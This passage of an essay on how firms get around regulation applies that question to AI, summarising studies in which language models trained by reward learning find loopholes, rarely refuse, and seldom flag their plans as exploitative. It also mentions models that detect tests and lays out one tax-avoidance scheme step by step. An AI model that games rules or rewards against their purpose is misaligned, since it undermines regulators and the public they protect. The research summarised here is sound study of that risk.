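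Good measurement cannot make up for a cap that is too loose. In 2025 coal plants' sulphur dioxide emissions rose by over 18%, to 705,000 tons, according to E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*. This total was so far below the 1990 law's cap that the cap did nothing to prevent the rise.

No AI law measures a model's conduct continuously, partly because nobody has an instrument for it. But a law can still count missing information against whoever failed to provide it. The November 2026 chip rule already does this when a data centre won't identify its customers. A safety law could similarly treat a missing test as a failed one. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, a refusal to confirm something may appear in the report but carries no penalty.

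### Laws that state a purpose

A legislature can also replace a precise rule with a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the two by asking when the law gets its content. Lawmakers who write a rule do the work before anyone acts. With a standard, each firm has to predict what a court will decide, and the court has to work it out for each case. A rule therefore costs more to write, while a standard costs more to follow and apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall once there are enough cases:

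break-even number of cases = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ extra cost per case under the standard

If a rule costs $5 million more to write than a standard but saves $20,000 per case, it pays for itself after 250 cases. On Kaplow's analysis, rules suit conduct that is common and similar, such as driving, and standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. Standards therefore seem better suited to frontier AI, where a handful of developers keep producing new systems, and rules to online age checks, which millions of people go through.

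Workarounds strengthen the case for standards. The legal scholar David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that a simple tax rule gives the wrong result for some unusual transactions, and that taxpayers then make those transactions common. Lawmakers have to keep adding detail to the rule to stop these transactions. A standard can cover the unusual cases without listing them, so the rest of the law can stay simpler.

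Many countries have therefore added a general anti-avoidance rule to their tax codes. Despite the name, it is a standard. Britain's, which dates from 2013, applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. An independent panel gives opinions on suspected cases. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel decided that one company's arrangement was not reasonable. The company had rewarded employees in gold bullion, much as earlier firms had used fine wine.

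American tax law has a similar test. Since 2010, a transaction subject to the test must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty for failing is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. The higher rate gives firms a reason to disclose what they do rather than hide it, as the invented firm did when it faced a standard.

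The main drawback of standards is that they make the law less predictable. A firm may act in good faith and learn years later that it broke the law, or it may be too cautious to do useful things that a court would have allowed. Standards can also be unfair, because officials may treat similar firms differently and small firms are less able to afford advice on what a vague duty means. Britain reduced these problems by targeting only extreme schemes, but this approach doesn't cover milder avoidance. Courts may also object to broad precautions where the law restricts political speech, as in the 2026 ruling on party spending.

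Standards don't always stay broad, either. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied attempts to stop creative accounting by relying on a transaction's substance instead of its legal form. After the share schemes of the 1980s, for example, Parliament extended the definition of a subsidiary to cover some companies over which another company actually exercised a dominant influence. McBarnet and Whelan argue that such broad concepts face steady pressure to become rules again. Companies ask what the words mean, regulators publish guidance, and courts create precedents. Lawyers can then design schemes around the guidance and precedents.

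The EU AI Act has already gone through part of this process. It left unclear when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines suggesting that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That makes the law much easier to follow, but a company can now plan to stay below the threshold by using 30%. There is also now a detailed code of practice for the Act's broad duty to reduce systemic risks. Such guidance leaves the broader duty in place, so a regulator can still challenge a scheme that follows the guidance but defeats its purpose. However, a firm that relied on the guidance would have a strong argument that the challenge was unfair.

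### Acting on a few suppliers

Regulators can save work by controlling a few suppliers instead of many users, as the EPA did when it limited how much lead refineries could add to gasoline. This works only while the suppliers are hard to replace.

In May 1995, American authorities shut down two companies that had supplied a large share of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions in California halved. But producers found other sources, and the price returned to normal within four months. Purity and hospital admissions returned to nearly their earlier levels within 18 months. The displacement share of a supply restriction can therefore rise from near zero to near one over time.

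Chip controls are the main upstream rule in AI, and they have lasted longer because new chip factories take years to build. Another option is to check a model before its release, when one company still controls it. Such a check would cover everyone who later used the model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for the government to examine frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

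Upstream control also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. A supplier that risks punishment for its customers' conduct may refuse lawful customers it has doubts about, and everyone else may have to pay more or prove who they are.

### Liability after harm

Liability makes a firm pay for damage after it occurs. It needs no proxy for harm, so a firm gains nothing by passing a test or staying under a threshold if victims can prove its product harmed them. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identified two main gaps. Liability gives a firm too little reason to be careful if the damage could exceed everything it owns, or if victims are unlikely to sue successfully because the harm is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace.

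Firms can exploit the first gap by putting dangerous work into a small company with few assets, and lawmakers can respond by requiring insurance. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Judson Boomhower (2019) studied what happened when Texas made oil and gas producers insure against the environmental costs of their wells. Environmental outcomes improved substantially among small producers, and most of the output they gave up moved to larger firms with better records. The requirement also ended some high-cost production.

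Both gaps exist in AI. A disaster could cost far more than even a large developer owns, and a cyberattack victim may be unable to show which model helped the attacker. Liability is more promising for ordinary damage. The EU's revised product liability law, which member countries must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control", including the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case may show how far a state can hold a developer responsible for actions that nobody at the company ordered.

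### Disclosure and whistleblowers

A regulator can close a gap only after learning about it. Since 2004, Britain has required sellers of certain tax avoidance schemes to describe them to the tax authority soon after first offering them. Parliament can then block a scheme before many people have used it. Disclosure under California's SB 53 mainly helps the state learn about harm. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

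Disclosure relies on the firm's honesty, so regulators also need information from employees. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. The comparison doesn't prove that rewards caused the difference, since health care may differ in other ways. Rewards can also encourage weak accusations, which take time to investigate.

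SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not reward them. Developers may not punish employees who work on managing critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators, and a dispute at OpenAI shows why that could matter. In October 2026 the company fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them told reporters they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an auditor less. But a company also has legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that would help an attacker, so a law could not sensibly protect every disclosure to an outsider.

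### The case for and against patching

Governments most often respond to a workaround by amending the rule. Amendments accumulate even in a successful program. The eCFR lists seven amendments since 1993 to the section that defines how to calculate a power plant's share of valid data, though some may not have been meant to stop gaming. Each amendment adds definitions and exceptions, which give lawyers more boundaries to exploit and honest firms more text to read.

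Patching schemes one at a time can favour large firms, because reading the law and designing a scheme cost about the same whatever a firm's size. Suppose the cheapest way around a rule costs 3 million. A small firm that could comply for 2 million will do so, while a large firm that would have to spend 50 million will use the scheme. If a patch closes that scheme and the next one costs 12 million, firms with compliance costs between 3 and 12 million will start to comply. The large firm will switch to the new scheme and can still undercut them.

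But in the same example, patching extended the rule to more firms and reduced what the large firm saves by getting around it from 47 million to 38 million. Another patch or two might make compliance cheaper than avoidance for that firm as well. People who judge a patch by whether anyone still gets around the rule will miss this effect.

How much a patch achieves depends on how good the next-best workaround is. Extending the British payroll charge to traded commodities gained almost nothing, because firms could use fine wine just as well. Blocking dozens of piracy sites instead of one achieved more, because it left users with worse options. The patches to the chip controls fall somewhere between these two cases.

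## AI systems as finders of loopholes

Patching a rule is worth more if the next workaround is expensive to find. American tax lawyers often do this searching, and they can charge over $1,000 an hour. AI systems may make the search much cheaper, both for firms that want a way around a rule and for the officials who write it. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI can find loopholes, mostly by testing it on rules whose loopholes are already known.

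### Why a regulation resembles a reward

Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a scoring system gives the answer a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward is a proxy for what the developer wants, so a model can learn to earn it in ways the developer never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, describes a system that was supposed to stack blocks and was rewarded according to the height of one block's bottom face. The system learned to turn that block upside down instead of stacking it.

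Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, argue that regulations have the same structure. Regulations set out measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, but often leave their purpose partly unstated. A model rewarded for doing well under a regulation may therefore learn to exploit the gap between its wording and its purpose. Unlike a training program, which applies a reward exactly as written, a court can consider what a rule was for.

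Schneier warned in 2021 that someone might tell an AI system to look for loopholes, or that the system might find one while pursuing another goal. He thought the second possibility was worse because people might never notice. Liu and colleagues tested the second possibility.

### An experiment with 72 sets of rules

Liu and colleagues built 32 of their 72 simulated settings by taking real rules that authorities had amended to close loopholes and removing the amendments. The rules included American ones on insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, and private ones such as airlines' ticket conditions and professional basketball's salary cap. The researchers planted loopholes in another 20 settings, and the last 20 moved those loopholes into invented worlds, such as magical academies.

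The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its instructions described the rules, its role and how outcomes would earn points, and asked for a high-scoring plan. They never told it to look for loopholes. In each setting, the process ran for ten rounds:

1. The model wrote six plans.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, worked out which actions each plan involved, what they would lead to in the simulation, and how many points that earned.
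3. A plan that broke the current rules got no reward. Any other plan got 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the valid plans.
4. Training adjusted the model towards the plans with higher rewards.
5. Gemini wrote a patch for each successful loophole, and the next round's instructions included it.

The researchers then checked how many of the removed amendments the model's strategies matched. For comparison, they gave the same model the same number of attempts without training it.

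| Method | Historical patches rediscovered | Strategies that matched a patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| No training, all plans written at once | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| No training, best plans combined and altered | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| No training, repeated attempts with patches shown | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Training helped, but the untrained model could already find more than half of the historical loopholes. Four other open models, the smallest with only 4 billion parameters, rediscovered 46 to 52% of the patches after the same training.

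The share of patches rediscovered may overstate how well AI systems find loopholes, because one plan can match several patches. In the airline setting, a single plan matched nine of the ten patches. The plan was to buy a ticket to a city beyond the real destination, when that was cheaper, and get off at the connection. Travellers would take only hand luggage and keep their frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings.

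### Why patching did not end it

In five settings, Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100. The model kept finding loopholes, including 64 in the drug-patent setting, where the system added 58 patches. Many patches covered only what had visibly earned points, without addressing the underlying mechanism, so the model could write a plan that complied with the new wording but worked in much the same way.

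The patches still seem to have left the model with worse options. The best scores came within the first 12 rounds in three settings and by round 50 in the other two, and scores later declined in four of the five. In four settings, no plan passed in the final round.

When the researchers multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones. This fits the earlier cost model, in which a higher fine does not deter a firm that stays within the letter of the law.

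The models' own safeguards did not prevent them from finding loopholes either. Models often refused when asked outright to hack a system, but almost never refused when asked to maximise a score. When the researchers asked models to review the loopholes they had found, the models flagged only 37% as exploitative.

### Discovery or memory?

Drug patents show how hard it is to tell whether a model has discovered a loophole or read about it. In the United States, a company that makes a brand-name drug can sue a generic competitor for patent infringement, which can delay approval of the generic by 30 months. Companies used to obtain several of these delays in a row, until Congress limited them to one per generic application in 2003. Some companies also paid generic makers to stay off the market, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such deals could violate antitrust law.

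The patches in the simulation followed the same order. The first stopped repeated delays, and the next limited payments to competitors. Later patches restricted other tactics, such as "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly altered drug to keep generics out. Bills in Congress would restrict some of these tactics, but none had become law by the time of the study. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that the model can anticipate reforms. But people had already debated these reforms in public, so the training data for both the model and Gemini, which wrote the patches, may have included those debates.

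The invented worlds are a better test because they contain no real institutions for a model to remember. The trained model still found 52% of the planted loopholes there, so memory of particular laws cannot fully explain its success. But the untrained model found more, 61%, when it wrote all its plans at once. Liu and colleagues think training had less to add because each of these settings centres on one planted loophole. Another possible explanation is that training mainly helps a model use what it has read about real rules.

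Another result suggests that the model learned a more general skill from training. A model trained only on the historical settings beat models trained directly on the planted ones by more than 15 percentage points. That model was the best of several saved versions, so the figure probably overstates how well the method works.

The experiment also relied on Gemini to run the simulation, write the patches and judge the matches. Gemini agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs of strategies and patches. But a match only means that a strategy targeted the same weakness as a real amendment. It does not show that the strategy would have worked against a real regulator, or how much harm it would have done.

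### Tests on tax law

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), tax experts judged whether schemes proposed by AI models would work. The researchers reconstructed 36 known American schemes, mostly from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. Reconstructing each one took an expert at least nine hours, partly because the authority leaves out the details that a taxpayer would need to copy the scheme. The researchers gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working one in 11 of 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 7. Both models are more than two years old, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

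One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. The taxpayer and some partners share an investment fund, which makes two opposite bets, so that one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose each bet moves by $100 and the taxpayer starts with 90% of the fund. The strategy has three steps:

1. The fund closes the losing bet, and the taxpayer gets $90 of the loss.
2. The partners put in more money, which cuts the taxpayer's share to, say, 10%.
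3. The fund closes the winning bet in the same tax year, and the taxpayer gets only $10 of the gain.

The taxpayer can now report a net loss of $80 even though the fund has lost nothing. The researchers searched court decisions and official documents and found no sign that anyone had proposed this before. But they had given the model the right sections of the law, which a tax adviser would first have to find.

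Models were much worse at recognising schemes that would fail. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each scheme so that it could not work, Claude 4 still called 20 of the 36 viable, and OpenAI's o3 called 12 viable. A firm or tax authority that used these models would have had to pay an expert to sort good ideas from bad ones. The team shared all 36 schemes with the tax authority's researchers but published only five, to avoid helping people who want to pay less tax.

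In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a selection of tax and company laws into computer code and had a program try thousands of ways to organise a multinational company. Each structure was for the same business in the same four countries, so large differences in profit after tax suggested a loophole. The most profitable structures included the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which technology companies used for years to move profits to tax havens. In that structure, an Irish company managed from Bermuda held the rights to the group's technology and licensed them through a Dutch company to the rest of the group.

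This is a weaker test of discovery, because the researchers chose laws they knew made the scheme possible. The main obstacle was translating the laws into code, which the language models they tried could not do reliably. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o similarly struggled to find a known contradiction in the American tax code without an expert's guidance, and a program that applied formal logic was more reliable.

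More recently, researchers quoted in Schneier's *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026) used language models to find a substantial number of loopholes in German law that, as far as they know, nobody had recorded. They published only those they thought would do no serious harm. They note that courts usually deal with loopholes by interpreting the law, so some of these might not work in practice.

### Who is using AI this way?

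There is little public evidence that firms or their advisers use AI to find new loopholes. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) is confident that major investment banks are secretly searching tax codes using AI, but offers no evidence. A bank that had found a valuable loophole would want to keep it secret, so the lack of public cases does not show that he is wrong.

Visible use is more ordinary and often goes badly. PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* cites a survey in which about a quarter of American workers planned to use AI to help with their 2026 tax returns, up from 11% a year earlier. It also describes a *New York Times* test in which four chatbots miscalculated the tax or refund in eight fictional cases by an average of more than $2,000. In a real case, a taxpayer got into trouble after an AI tool wrongly advised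 that cryptocurrency income under $3,000 did not have to be reported. Farris (2026) writes in *AI is creating a new class of tax liability* that accountants now have to talk clients out of tax ideas that AI has made up. These taxpayers may break the law while believing they have found a legal way to avoid tax.

Tax authorities also increasingly use AI to analyse returns and flag anomalies, according to an International Monetary Fund report cited in Mint's *How AI is reshaping tax scrutiny*. This should help them catch evasion, but an unusual return may be lawful.

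### Who gains when both sides use AI?

In the Belfer Center essay, Schneier argued that AI would eventually favour the people who write the rules, because anyone could run a bill through an AI system before the vote and legislators could fix the loopholes it found. He expected a dangerous transition, however, because all the older laws would still be in force. Both the benefit and the danger can already be seen in software. According to Schneier, Firefox's developers used an Anthropic model to find 271 security flaws and fixed them all, but many other systems never get such repairs.

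Laws take much longer to fix than software. A company can often fix a program within days, while changing the tax code usually takes years, and lobbyists may block the change. Schneier's example is the "carried interest" loophole, which lets investment managers pay a lower tax rate on part of their earnings and which several American administrations have tried to close. AI can find loopholes like this faster, but legislators still have to vote to close them.

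Private firms have other advantages. They can adopt new tools without the procedures that slow a government department. They also know their own business better than any official, and they can study a published law in private for as long as they like. A firm needs only one workaround that holds up, whereas legislators have to anticipate all of them. If thousands of firms use AI to produce plausible schemes, courts may not have time to consider each one, even under a broad standard that would let them strike down most of the schemes.

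Speed matters most for loopholes that courts cannot deal with in time. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes work by Sadler and Sherburn on "legal zero-days", newly discovered flaws in the law that could do serious damage immediately and would take a long time to repair. The term is borrowed from computer security. A scheme that only saves tax is less urgent, because the government can still recover the money if it wins in court.

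Governments have advantages that software companies lack. They decide when a law takes effect, so they can spend months testing a draft before any firm can act on it. They can also shape how disputes are settled, for example by creating a specialist tribunal or making firms get approval before they try something new. Requiring approval leaves much less room for creative schemes, but it also delays or prevents useful activity that nobody wanted to ban.

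Testing a draft law for loopholes helps most if the government's tools are at least as good as the firms'. Suppose a draft has 20 loopholes and the best current system finds 12. If legislators close those 12 without creating new ones, a firm with the same system will find none. But the text stays the same while AI improves, so next year's system might find four of the remaining eight. Legislators would therefore need to keep testing the law after passing it and have a quick way to amend it.

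Cheaper searches could also change which firms avoid a rule. In the invented example of patching, a small firm complied for 2 million because the cheapest scheme cost 3 million. If AI cut the cost of the scheme to 1 million, the small firm would use it too. AI makes research and drafting cheaper, but it does less to reduce the other obstacles that Fleischer identified, such as having to pay a bank or trust the other side of a deal. AI should therefore spread schemes that a firm can carry out alone faster than schemes that need several partners. A scheme is harder to hide from the authorities when thousands of small firms use it.

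## What the comparisons are used to argue about regulating AI

Opponents and supporters of AI regulation both cite the ways people have got around earlier rules. Opponents conclude that new rules will fail or make matters worse. Some supporters conclude that the rules must cover more, while others conclude that the rules should rely less on measures firms can easily game.

### Relying on existing law

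Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues against most laws written specially for AI:

1. Legislators cannot learn enough about a fast-changing technology to write good rules for it.
2. They therefore depend on the largest companies for advice, and the rules end up favouring those companies.
3. A rule about one technology leaves nearly identical conduct untouched when people do it some other way, and it soon goes out of date.
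4. The general law of fraud, injury, contract and property already covers most of the harm, whatever tool someone uses to cause it.

He concludes that legislatures should seldom pass such laws, and should leave courts to apply the general law case by case.

California's 2018 privacy law is one of his examples. A property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed through their own law to head it off. Lobbyists and industry insiders supplied some of the language and softened the requirements. Large firms could also absorb the costs more easily than small ones. More recently, the small social network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi rather than check its users' ages as a new state law required.

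But a law can favour large firms and still work. Dickinson accepts that the California law gave users meaningful new rights, and strict limits on lead worked even though some large American refiners backed them for their own advantage. Legislators can also spare small firms, as California did in SB 53, though this creates another threshold that firms can try to stay under.

Dickinson's longest example partly undermines his proposal. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access", which some lawyers took to cover an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

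Dickinson presents this as a warning against laws about particular technologies. But the trouble came from a broad phrase, whose meaning courts took 25 years after the 1996 extension to settle, and he would have courts interpret broad principles for AI too. Broad standards also give officials more discretion than precise rules do, and he fears that officials will use their discretion to punish opponents and protect allies. In his favour, courts have had centuries to work out what fraud means, whereas the 1986 phrase was new. That experience helps with familiar wrongs such as a deceptive website, but less with a kind of damage that nobody has caused before.

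### Pushing the work to worse places

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. That September the AI researcher Nora Belrose replied in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Part of her case was about workarounds:

1. Some countries would not join a pause.
2. The least careful researchers would move to those countries, work for laboratories there remotely, or carry on in secret.
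3. Other laboratories would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building smaller models that used their parameters more efficiently.
4. The pause would therefore hold back careful developers and help careless ones.

Events since then support parts of this. Chinese developers rented restricted chips in other countries, although they were getting around export controls, not a safety rule. Small models overtook larger ones, though developers had commercial reasons to build them anyway. But there is no good evidence that a frontier developer has moved abroad to escape a safety law, and the industries with the highest pollution costs also turned out to be hard to move. Current laws are much milder than a pause and give developers less reason to leave, so her prediction about a pause remains untested.

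A rule can reduce total danger even if it drives some dangerous work abroad. If 40% of the work moves and the rest stops, total danger rises only if the work that moves becomes more than 2.5 times as dangerous (1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5). To support the argument that a rule would backfire, Belrose would need a similar figure for how careless the new developers would be.

A rule may also do harm when firms obey it rather than get around it. The economist Roland Fryer (2026), in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, writes that he is working with companies that have dropped hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, although the algorithms gave more meritocratic results than human judgment alone. If he is right, rules against discrimination have increased it at these companies. Fryer names no companies and gives no figures in the published extract, so it is hard to know how common this is.

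### Futility and perversity

The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, described such arguments long before anyone applied them to AI. The lecture grew into his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. He studied opposition to the French Revolution, to wider voting rights and to the welfare state, and found three recurring claims:

- **Perversity:** the reform will achieve the opposite of what it aims for.
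- **Futility:** the reform will change nothing that matters.
- **Jeopardy:** the reform may be desirable in itself, but it will endanger something valuable that people have already won.

When people get around a rule, futility means a displacement share of 1, and perversity means a share above 1. Jeopardy refers to losses that the share doesn't measure, such as less innovation or freedom of speech.

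Hirschman observed that it is difficult to make both the futility and perversity claims about the same reform. For example, a critic might say that an AI safety law will have no effect because every developer will get around it, and also that it will cripple American developers and let China overtake them. The second claim requires the law to have a large effect, because developers who could all get around it cheaply would not be crippled.

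A reviewer of Hirschman's book in the conservative magazine Chronicles doubts that the two claims conflict. Hirschman's example was welfare payments. The money can damage poor people's choices only if it reaches them, but according to the futility claim it goes to someone else. The reviewer answers that some of it can reach the poor while much of it pays middle-class administrators.

Critics of AI rules can likewise argue that careless developers will escape the rules while careful ones comply and fall behind. This argument is consistent, but critics who make it can no longer claim that the law has no effect. Whether the law does more harm than good then depends on how many developers escape it and how dangerous those developers are.

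Recognising one of these claims does not refute it, a point Mises Review quotes Hirschman conceding to his critics. For example, British Columbia's shorter halibut season was a perverse rule, and anyone who predicted that would have been right. Cass Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, finds that evidence sometimes supports the three claims, but people often make them without any.

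Supporters of reform have their own stock arguments. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, lists the claims that standing still is dangerous, that good reforms always reinforce one another, and that resisting history is useless. He thinks both sides' arguments can convey urgent warnings and are easy to misuse. Critics of the status quo also use the futility claim, for instance when they dismiss AI companies' voluntary commitments as window dressing.

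Dickinson avoids the contradiction by saying explicitly that regulation is not futile. His main complaint is that special laws for each technology put the stability and fairness of general law at risk, which is closer to jeopardy.

### Regulating without fragile proxies

Other writers accept that governments should act on AI but expect the usual kind of rule to fail. Their reasoning is roughly this:

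1. Officials cannot easily observe how dangerous an AI system is, so they regulate a proxy such as its risk category or training compute.
2. Firms know more about their systems than officials do, and will adjust them to satisfy the proxy.
3. The law should therefore penalise the harm itself, or give firms a reason to reveal what they know.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, focuses on risk categories like those in the EU AI Act. A company can split a high-risk system into modules or rebrand it, and the harm may then reappear where officials are not looking. Paz proposes that regulators map who is likely to respond to a rule and how, simulate those responses before the rule takes effect, and keep revising it afterwards. He reasons from the general theory of complex systems and does not measure how much harm moves. In older fields, the amount that reappeared elsewhere ranged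 from very little to more than the rule had removed. Constant revision also gives lobbyists more chances to weaken a rule.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which favours regulatory restraint, recommends periodic reviews and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless legislators renew it. Sunset clauses remove obsolete rules, but they can also remove useful ones if opponents block the renewal vote.

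Fryer proposes letting firms choose between two sets of rules. According to *WSJ Opinion*, a summary of his article, a firm on one track would face light duties but open itself fully to a certified auditor. A firm on the other track could keep its secrets but would pay for all the harm it caused. In a hypothetical case, the open track costs any firm $2 million, plus a $50 million penalty if the auditor finds that it has hidden a danger. The auditor finds hidden dangers 80% of the time. The safe firm expects to cause $5 million of harm and the risky firm $30 million.

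| | Open track | Liability track | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe firm | $2 million | $5 million | Open |
| Risky firm | $2 million + $40 million = $42 million | $30 million | Liability |

Each firm's choice of track shows the regulator how risky it is. But if the auditor found only 40% of hidden dangers, the open track would cost the risky firm $22 million, and the firm would pretend to be safe. The scheme therefore depends on good auditors, as the old system in Gujarat did. The liability track would also be too cheap for a firm that could cause more damage than it can pay for. Some firms also do not know how risky they are, as the summary acknowledges for start-ups. Large developers can have the same problem if their models behave differently in tests.

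*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines what happens when developers and regulators disagree about the risk. Suppose a new system would earn its developer $50 million but might cause $1 billion of damage, which the developer would have to pay for. The developer puts the chance of damage at 1%, expects to pay $10 million and releases the system. The regulator puts the chance at 10%. If the regulator is right, the expected damage is $100 million and the release is a mistake. A larger charge could offset the developer's optimism, but the regulator cannot see how optimistic each developer is.

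Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial under controlled conditions. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they found that compulsory testing and liability together came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap, even when developers could not pay for all the damage. Both proposals need trials that reveal the risk, which is hard if a model can detect that it is being tested.

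Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, propose requiring each AI company to buy oversight from a private regulator licensed by the government. They hope that private regulators will be better than legislatures at turning legal aims into technical requirements, while elected governments remain responsible for the aims. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as Gujarat's factories could with their auditors. The government could withdraw a lenient regulator's licence, but only if it could independently check the regulator's work.

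### Wider coverage and stronger enforcement

In The Regulatory Review's *Why Is Tech Regulation so Hard?* (2026), the policy scholar Ido Sivan-Sevilla treats workarounds as a reason for stronger regulation:

1. Technology rules often threaten the way companies make money, so companies avoid meaningful compliance as far as they can.
2. Vague laws let them choose a convenient meaning.
3. Regulators have too few experts and too little access to discover what companies are doing.
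4. Governments should therefore write requirements that software can check, support independent monitors, and give regulators help with enforcement.

Sivan-Sevilla and Dickinson agree that officials know too little and that companies have too much influence over the law. Dickinson concludes that governments should make fewer rules, while Sivan-Sevilla concludes that they should change the balance of power. They mainly disagree about whether governments can become competent enough to regulate technology well.

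A requirement that software can check is also a proxy that firms can game. They gamed the European fuel test even though it was very precise. Sivan-Sevilla's independent monitors would help if they could measure what happens in ordinary use, as the engineers who caught Volkswagen did. But companies can obstruct them. Facebook, for example, shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements.

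*Regulation Works*, an essay from June 2026, argues that anyone who expects the market to deal with the harms of AI should have to explain why AI would be different from earlier industries. Makers of cigarettes, cars and chemicals denied that their products did harm, then said the evidence was uncertain, then said customers would demand safety if they wanted it. Many of them changed only when the law made the harm expensive for them.

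Its examples are mostly successes, so they cannot show how often regulation works. Some are also less clear than they look. For example, it credits Britain's Clean Air Act of 1956 with ending London's deadly smogs, but the Act required tall factory chimneys, which can send pollution elsewhere, as they did in the United States.

Both sides of the argument cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Regulation Works* praises Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who refused to approve thalidomide in the early 1960s. The drug caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children elsewhere. Dickinson answers that the agency is too cautious, because the public blames it for approving a bad drug but hardly notices the patients who suffer while a good one is delayed. Both points can be true. An AI regulator would face the same incentives, and its critics would have trouble counting the benefits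 people never received.

The most far-reaching proposal is to restrict AI worldwide. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025):

1. If anyone builds an AI far more capable than humans with anything like current methods, it will probably kill everyone.
2. A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to build it.
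3. Training such a system takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make.
4. Governments should therefore agree to stop the work everywhere and enforce the agreement by monitoring chips.

In November 2025, researchers at the institute published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s.

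Such a treaty would close many of the gaps in current law, because moving abroad or keeping a model inside the company would no longer help. But it would be very hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, and smugglers have already got large numbers of chips past American export controls. The limits would also have to fall as developers learned to do more with less compute. Supporters can reply that China never agreed to the American controls, whereas governments that believed the danger threatened them too would have their own reasons to enforce a treaty. The case for the treaty depends on the claim that such an AI would probably kill everyone. Someone who thinks that risk is very low will see the treaty as a huge burden with little benefit.

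### How AI differs from the older fields

**Few companies train frontier models or make the chips for them.** Officials can watch each one closely, which favours firm regulation. But a few rich companies can organise to influence the law much more easily than millions of users can, as Dickinson fears. Having few companies to watch also becomes less of an advantage as smaller developers match older frontier models with far less compute.

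**Software is almost free to copy**, whereas a company that moves a steelworks abroad still has to make every tonne of steel there. Once a model's files have spread, no government can reliably get them all back. This supports the argument that rules will not bind people who run downloaded models, but it also strengthens the case for checking models before release.

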